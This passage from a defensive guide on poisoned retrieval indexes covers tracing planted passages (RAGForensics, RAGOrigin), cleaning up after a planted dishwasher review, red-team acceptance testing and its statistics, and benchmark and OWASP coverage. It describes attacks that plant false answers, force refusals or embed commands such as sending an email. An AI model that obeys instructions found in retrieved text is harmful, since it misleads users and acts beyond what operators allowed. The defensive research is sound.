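2. Show the judge each passage with the question and the wrong answer. Ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer, whether or not the answer is true.
3. Set aside the passages that the judge marks "yes", and search again without them.
4. Stop when the judge has cleared five passages.

If the top five results are all planted passages, the judge marks all five. The next search returns five legitimate passages, and the process ends after ten judgments.

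Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three benchmarks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4–99.6% of passages correctly. They also tried planted texts designed to fool the judge, either by claiming to lead to the correct answer or by including it. Accuracy stayed between 96.4% and 100%.

Removing the passages that RAGForensics found cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0–12%, but only 40–84% of the answers became correct, because the model often had nothing else to answer from. Also adding a short correct text for each question brought this to 96–100%, but that requires somebody to know the correct answer. The method also marks the added text as the latest information and instructs the model to prefer it. Like source labels, that marker should come only from the operator's own records.

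### Who Taught the Lie?

RAGOrigin, the three-step system in *Who Taught the Lie?*, starts from the same question and wrong answer but doesn't use a judge to assess each passage.

RAGOrigin narrows the search for planted passages by ranking the whole index by similarity to the question and testing the passages in blocks of five. The language model answers the question from each block alone, and a second model checks whether the result matches the wrong answer. The search stops when only half of the tested blocks have produced a match. If five planted passages fill the first block, the search stops after the second block and leaves ten passages. If 15 fill the first three blocks, it stops after the sixth and leaves 30.

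**Score each passage.** Three scores measure how similar the passage is to the question, how easily a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and how easily it can predict the wrong answer from the passage. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, where 0 is the average, and takes their mean:

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

In an invented example, a planted review and a legitimate manual page are both about error 47, but only the review leads to the wrong answer. The review scores 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, for a mean of 1.2, while the manual page scores 0.8, 0.7 and −0.9, for a mean of 0.2.

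**Separate the groups.** Clustering divides the passages into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin blames the group with the higher average.

In the main tests, on nine attacks and five benchmarks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of legitimate passages and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. It did about as well on a combined index of 16.7 million texts. Each trace took about two seconds on a server with eight graphics processors, against about 1.3 seconds to answer an ordinary question. The outside model cost at most $0.0004 per report, not counting the server. RAGForensics took about as long and cost about as much.

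The two systems differ most on attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer. These are RAGForensics's results on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Planted passages missed | Attack success after removing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (false answer) | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming (refusal) | 61% | 68% |
| Phantom (refusal) | 79% | 90% |
| AgentPoison (refusal) | 80% | 93% |

RAGOrigin missed none of these planted passages, and removing the passages it flagged stopped all four attacks. Instructions in the planted passages misled the judge in RAGForensics, whereas RAGOrigin measures how a passage affects the answer. The comparison comes from RAGOrigin's developers, but they also developed RAGForensics.

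RAGOrigin always splits the passages into two groups, so it always labels some of them as the cause of a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the fault probably lies in its training. This check correctly identified 97% of the cases without an attack. A wrong passage that a customer wrote in good faith would still reach the tracing step, where RAGOrigin would probably treat it like a planted one, so staff have to work out the writer's intent themselves.

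Both systems look for the cause of one particular wrong answer. Neither can trace attacks that aim to produce any wrong answer rather than a specific one, and RAGOrigin doesn't yet handle conversations with several turns. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which its developers claim finds planted passages before anyone has reported a wrong answer.

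An attacker could also exploit tracing by reporting a correct answer as wrong to get a legitimate document deleted. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the results, and tracing errors are another reason to do so. If the manufacturer traced 100 reports a day and each trace examined five legitimate passages, a 3% error rate would mean wrongly blaming 15 of them every day. The software should be able to quarantine a review by itself, but only staff should be able to remove a manual page.

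### Removing the document

Once a person has confirmed the cause, the order of the work matters:

1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, the passages and their records to a store that the assistant can't search. Tracing systems rerun the search, so they need the index as it was.
2. **Isolate the source.** Stop the retriever from returning the writer's passages, and hold new text from the same source in quarantine. Turn off the answer cache for the subject.
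3. **Find everything by the same writer.** Look up the writer's account in the provenance records. Then search for similar wording under other accounts, since an attacker may have several.
4. **Find everything derived from those passages.** This covers summaries, cached answers, saved memories and any text written from them in turn.
5. **Delete the text and the embeddings, then rebuild the index.** Some databases only mark embeddings as deleted until the rebuild. Sign a new root, so that the application rejects an old backup.
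6. **Block the original.** Otherwise the indexer will collect the page again on its next visit. Block the address and the account as well as the content hash, since any edit changes the hash.
7. **Rerun the affected questions**, and compare the claims in the answers, since the wording varies from run to run.
8. **Notify the readers** who received the wrong answer.

Isolating documents before deleting them stops the harm within minutes, while staff may need days to find all the copies. If the manufacturer isolated every review and forum post, it would lose 70% of its index. Isolating one account's posts and holding new posts would remove far less, but could miss a second account.

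Step 4 is practical only if the application recorded the inputs to each text the model wrote. Without those records, staff have to search for the claim itself, which a summary may have reworded.

### One planted review

Suppose a seller of spare parts posts a review in which it says error 47 means a dead pump and recommends a pump from its own shop. The fault is really in the water sensor. The indexer splits the review into two passages, and the assistant begins recommending the pump, with a correct link to the review. After 11 days, a customer complains that the new pump didn't help.

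The log shows that both passages from the review were in the prompt. Staff blank them out and rerun the model, and the new answer gives the sensor as the cause. They then look for copies. All the figures are invented.

| Where the copies are | Texts | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stored original and the cleaned copy used for scanning | 2 | 0 |
| Passages in the index | 2 | 2 |
| Monthly summary of reviews | 1 | 1 |
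| Cached answers | 9 | 0 |
| Customers' saved memories | 4 | 4 |
| Support tickets into which customers pasted the answer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 10 |

One review has left 31 items. Deleting the two passages and their embeddings removes four of them, but eight searchable texts would still recommend the pump, and none would include the seller's name.

Staff can use the records to find 25 of the 31 items. The tickets are harder to find because customers pasted in the advice themselves, and no record connects it to the review.

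Next, staff search the logs for answers that used any of the known copies. The review's own passages were in the prompts for 36 answers, and another 12 used only the summary or a saved memory. Of these 48 answers, 30 recommended the pump, and a search for the review alone would have missed eight of those.

Staff delete the 25 items, rebuild the index and rerun all 48 questions. Two answers still recommend the pump, because the search now returns the tickets. Staff search the tickets for the pump's product name, find all three that contain the pasted advice, and remove that advice but keep the customers' own descriptions of the fault. They check the logs again for answers that used those tickets, then rerun the two questions, and both answers now give the sensor as the cause.

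Staff quarantine the six other reviews from the seller's account until someone has read them. Staff also quarantine posts from two accounts that were opened on the same day and praise the same shop.

Of the 30 customers who received the wrong advice, 26 had logged in. The manufacturer writes to tell them which claim was wrong, what the correct advice is and what to do if they have already bought a pump. It can't contact the other four, so it posts the correction on the support page for error 47 and has the assistant show it to anyone who asks about that code.

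## Measuring whether the controls work

The dishwasher manufacturer learned of the planted review only because a customer complained. It can look for such weaknesses before release with an acceptance test. It first sets limits on how often its controls may fail. Testers then attack a copy of the application, and the manufacturer releases the assistant only if the failure rates stay within those limits.

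### One measure for each question

| Property | What the testers do | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Plant false passages on subjects that customers ask about | Answers that endorse the false claim |
| Integrity | Alter stored text, embeddings and labels, and restore an old backup | Altered or outdated passages that reach the prompt |
| Permission | Ask questions as a reader who may not see the answer | Questions for which the retriever returns a forbidden passage |
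| Authority | Plant passages containing a command, such as one to send an email | Runs in which the application carries out the command |

To test permission controls, testers need to examine what the retriever returned as well as the answer, because the model may happen not to repeat a forbidden passage. To test whether retrieved text can direct the application, they should count how often the model tried to follow instructions in that text, as well as how often those instructions were carried out. The difference between the two counts shows how much the software outside the model contributes to blocking them.

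An assistant that refused every question would never repeat a false claim or obey a command. Each result therefore needs three more figures: clean accuracy (the share of questions that the assistant answers correctly when nobody is attacking), the share that it refuses, and the delay. These invented results compare two controls:

| | No control | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 60% | 5% | 1% |
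| Correct answers without an attack | 90% | 88% | 61% |
| Refusals without an attack | 3% | 4% | 35% |
| Wrong answers without an attack | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Typical delay | 1.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 17 seconds |

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 questions a day and attackers target ten of them. Control A lets through one successful attack every two days, and control B one every ten days. But B prevents about 2,900 correct answers a day, compared with 200 for A. For questions about error codes, the manufacturer would probably choose A. For suppliers' bank details, where one wrong answer can cost more than many refusals, it might choose B.

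### Who plays the attacker

People who build a control tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind, so someone else should attack it too. Xu and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its secrets. In the manufacturer's case, the testers would get the code, the thresholds and the source weights, but not the passwords or the indexer's signing key.

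The trust map determines what the testers may write:

| The testers act as | What they may do |
|---|---|
| A forum user | Publish five posts from each of two accounts |
| A supplier | Email one PDF |
| A repair firm | Ask 50 questions a day from each of its accounts |
| A database administrator | Change any stored text or embedding, but not sign records |

The testers should fix these limits in advance, because an attacker who may plant fifty posts will usually do better than one who may plant five. They also need many trial runs on the copy, so they can reword a text that failed and try again. Mohanty and colleagues would not have found the weakness in their admission screen if they had used a fixed set of texts.

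Real attackers seldom know customers' exact questions. The manufacturer could take 200 questions about error 47 from last month's logs and tell the testers only the subject. After the testers plant their texts, the assistant would answer all 200 questions, and staff would count how many answers changed. The final score should come from questions that nobody used to adjust the controls.

### What 100 attempts can show

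If one of 100 test attacks succeeds, the measured success rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. This is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. Only about 2.5% of such tests would have one success or none if the true rate were 5.4%, and only about 2.5% would have any success if it were 0.03%.

| Successful attacks | Attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
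|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The second and third rows overlap so much that the test can't show which control is better. Testers need about 370 attempts with no successes, or about 560 with one, to show by the same standard that the rate is below 1%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten wordings of each of ten questions give 100 attempts, but an attack that works on one wording will often work on the other nine. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wordings per question and r measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With ten wordings and an r of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 100 attempts count as about 18 independent ones. No successes in 18 attempts is compatible with a true success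 rate of up to 18.5%.

Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't show how the system would do on different ones. Mohanty and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1 ± 0.0% for their full system against the original PoisonedRAG texts, from three trials on 100 questions. The ± describes only how much the trials differed from each other. The interval up to 5.4% is a better guide to how another 100 questions would turn out.

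Small changes in clean accuracy are hard to measure too. With 1,000 questions, a measured accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%, which is too wide to detect a loss of two points. Testers can detect smaller changes by asking the same questions with and without the control and comparing only the answers that changed. If 35 answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the net loss is 20 answers, or two points. If the control had no effect on accuracy, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the control probably does reduce accuracy.

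The acceptable attack success rate depends on how often an attacker can try. If each forum post has an independent 1% chance of changing an answer, an attacker who writes 100 posts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Three filters that each miss 10%

Organisations often put several filters in a row, expecting each to catch what the others missed. If three filters each miss 10% of planted passages and their errors are independent, 0.1% of the passages get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three miss the same passages, 10% get through, the same as with one filter.

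Most real combinations fall between these results. Suppose some passages get past all three filters for the same reason, for example because they are fluent and contain no instructions. Each filter still misses 10% in total, and its other errors are independent.

| Passages that fool all three for the same reason | Passages that get through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

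The shared weakness accounts for almost the whole result. Even if only one passage in 100 exploits it, the combined controls let through about ten times as many passages as they would if they failed independently. Attackers who know the design will look for passages that exploit the weakness, so these passages may be much rarer in a test with old attack texts than in a real attack.

To measure the overlap, the testers should run every filter on every planted passage, even after an earlier filter has rejected it. They can then count how many of the first filter's misses the second one catches. Suppose the second filter catches 90% of ordinary passages. If it also catches 90 of 100 passages that the first filter missed, it is doing as well on those as it usually does. If it catches only 20, the filters share a weakness.

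Directly confirming a success rate as low as 0.1% takes about 3,700 independent attempts without a success. A rate that low in a report based on 100 attempts probably comes from multiplying the filters' separate error rates.

### Where research has concentrated

The survey by Xu and colleagues classifies each paper by the first point at which its attack or defence acts:

| First point of action | Attack papers | Defence papers |
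|---|---|---|
| Documents, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| The search and its ranking | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text and the writing of the answer | 1 | 21 |
| Access to protected information | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 64 | 56 |

Many of the 33 defences in the second and third rows, including RobustRAG in the third, try to stop planted documents after the search has found them. The first row therefore doesn't mean that 38 attacks have no defence.

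The survey's other large gap is in attacks on unknown questions or records, with 31 attack papers and 2 defence papers. Both defences mainly protect confidential information. The survey counted each defence by the setting in which researchers presented it, so other defences might also work on unforeseen questions, though their developers haven't shown this.

Few defences have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. Xu and colleagues identify two exceptions, RobustRAG and RAGShield. RAGShield checks figures against several sources.

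These counts depend on how the survey chose its papers. The search returned 17,256 records up to 30 April 2026. A language model helped to reduce them to 552 eligible papers. Experts selected 132 of those, and following references added three more, for a total of 135. That is about a quarter of the eligible papers, so a different selection could change the proportions. A gap as wide as 42 to 4 would probably remain, but small differences between rows might not.

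### Why headline success rates can't be ranked

Three well-known figures measure different things:

| Work | What the headline figure measures | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 97% of target questions received the attacker's answer | Knows the questions and adds five passages for each |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Answers moved by 0.49 on an opinion scale from 0 to 2 | Knows the topic but not the exact questions |
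| RobustRAG | 31–38% of answers to news questions stay correct, with a guarantee | Knows the defence and controls a limited number of passages |

A higher figure is worse for the operator in the first two rows and better in the third. The 31–38% also can't be compared with a defence that "stops 90% of attacks", because the guarantee covers attacks nobody has tried.

The same attack succeeds at different rates in different systems. Mohanty and colleagues reused the original PoisonedRAG texts against an undefended application on the same benchmark, Natural Questions, and measured a success rate of 79% instead of 97%. They attribute the difference to the embedding model and the language models they used. They also cite the PoisonedRAG paper's finding that the rate fell to 41% when the application passed 50 passages to the language model. An attack success rate of 45% with a defence in place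 could therefore mean that the defence halved the rate or did nothing, depending on the system's rate without it.

Each result should come with the attack's success rate on the same system without the controls. Xu and colleagues propose a card that also records the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, the system under attack, the assumptions, whether the attacker adapted to the controls, accuracy without an attack, delay and uncertainty. For the manufacturer, part of a card might read "five posts per question from one forum account, attacker knows the filters, top five passages, 400 questions". Another team could then repeat the test or see that it doesn't match their situation.

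### What the benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks spare an organisation from building every attack itself. This comparison of four of them follows Xu and colleagues' descriptions:

| Benchmark | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAG Security Bench | 13 kinds of poisoning that cause false answers or refusals, with defences, in designs from a simple search to agents | Leaks of protected text |
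| SafeRAG | Irrelevant, conflicting and toxic text and forced refusals, injected at each stage | Leaks, and comparison of several defences |
| OpenRAG-Soc | False claims and hidden instructions in web and social media text, with defences | Leaks and forced refusals |
| RAGuard-Bench | Misinformation that already existed on the web | Leaks, forced refusals and attackers who adapt |

All four mainly use fixed questions, so none of them shows how a control copes with an attack on a whole subject.

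RAGuard-Bench, which is unrelated to the defence called RAGuard, is the benchmark closest to the honest errors in the manufacturer's tickets. People wrote its false texts for other people, whereas researchers usually generate planted texts with a language model. A filter tuned on generated texts may therefore perform differently on real misinformation. But the people who wrote the false texts weren't trying to evade a filter, so a good score on RAGuard-Bench doesn't predict how well the filter would work against a determined attacker.

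Other benchmarks fill some of the gaps. PoisonArena has several attackers compete over the same questions and also tests rewordings of those questions that the attackers didn't have. KE-Bench measures how much of an unknown collection someone can copy by asking questions, and is the only one of the survey's 15 evaluation studies that centres on such a broad aim. MedPriv-Bench measures both leaks of medical information and how useful the answers remain. Their results don't combine into one score, because studies of leakage count different things, such as correct guesses about whether a document is present, exact copies of text or personal details recovered.

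Two of the four properties get little attention. Xu and colleagues use "integrity" to mean that an attacker can't change the output, not that the stored text is unchanged. They describe no benchmark that edits a stored record to see whether the application detects the change, or that withdraws a reader's access and measures how long the withdrawal takes to apply. An organisation has to write those tests itself. They are the easiest of the four kinds to run, because software can check without any judgement whether a hash matches or a forbidden passage was returned.

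### What the OWASP and NIST texts ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, keeps a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 list has an entry on the kind of index described here, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. Its demands fall into four groups:

| Demand in the 2025 entry | What an organisation can test | What a test can't settle |
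|---|---|---|
| Detailed access controls and strict separation of datasets | Whether any forbidden passage comes back | Whether every possible question is safe |
| Validated data, from trusted and verified sources only | Whether files with hidden text or unknown senders get in | Which sources deserve trust |
| Thorough review and labelling of combined datasets | Whether labels match the originals in a random sample | How thorough is enough |
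| Detailed, unalterable logs and a prompt response | Whether an administrator can edit a log, and whether staff can reconstruct an old answer | Which behaviour counts as suspicious |

If the manufacturer took the second demand literally, it would remove the tickets, reviews and forum posts, which make up 96% of its index. The entry offers no weaker rule for sources that are useful but unreliable. For white text in a CV, it recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. Detecting hidden content helps, but ignoring formatting does not, because the tool then returns the white text as ordinary text.

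The entry also covers a side effect of retrieval, which can make an assistant more factual but less sympathetic, as when someone overwhelmed by student debt receives only repayment advice. The other tests wouldn't detect this, and clean accuracy wouldn't fall, so staff would have to compare the tone of answers with and without retrieval.

The 2025 entry doesn't include signed records or a time limit for deletions. *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* (Eric, 2026), an article for a Taiwanese developer site, describes an experiment in which a model kept using a withdrawn document until the collection was rebuilt. The manufacturer can measure how long it takes to remove a harmless document, in the same way as it times a revoked account.

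The new edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The entry on embeddings dropped from eighth place to ninth, with its scope unchanged according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). In Eric's reading (*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, 2026), the entry still mainly calls for a store that enforces permissions. SC Media reports a warning, not spelled out in the 2025 text, that attackers in a shared system may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when the login controls work.

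The manufacturer can test that warning with 200 trials, tossing a coin in each to decide whether to add a certain document to one repair firm's records. Testers logged in as another firm then ask questions and guess whether the document is there. Testers with no information would usually guess right between 86 and 114 times. A score of 130 would show that information passes between the firms, even if no forbidden passage appears in an answer.

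The entry on leaks of a system's own instructions has also changed, which affects what an application may put in its prompt. It now covers all hidden context, including retrieved policy text, and Invicti reports that developers should assume readers can discover that context.

Ninth place in OWASP's ranking of LLM risks is a poor reason to secure the index last. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents the other 25%. Prompt injection stayed first although, as Invicti reports, the incident data alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes the low incident count to defenders working hard to block prompt injection, so that fewer attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or went unnoticed. An application that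 answers from an index is also exposed to prompt injection, data poisoning (ranked fifth) and misinformation (ranked seventh).

NIST's guidance is more general. Its AI Risk Management Framework and the companion document on generative AI, AI 600-1, are voluntary. They divide the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and each organisation decides how much risk it accepts. The 2026 OWASP edition has an appendix that links its ten risks to both documents and seven other frameworks, so an organisation can use one set of test results for several reviews, though it still has to choose the limits.

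Some of the untestable demands become testable once an organisation attaches a number to them. The manufacturer could define a prompt response as isolating a reported source within two hours. It could then plant a harmless false review, without warning the staff on duty, and time their response.
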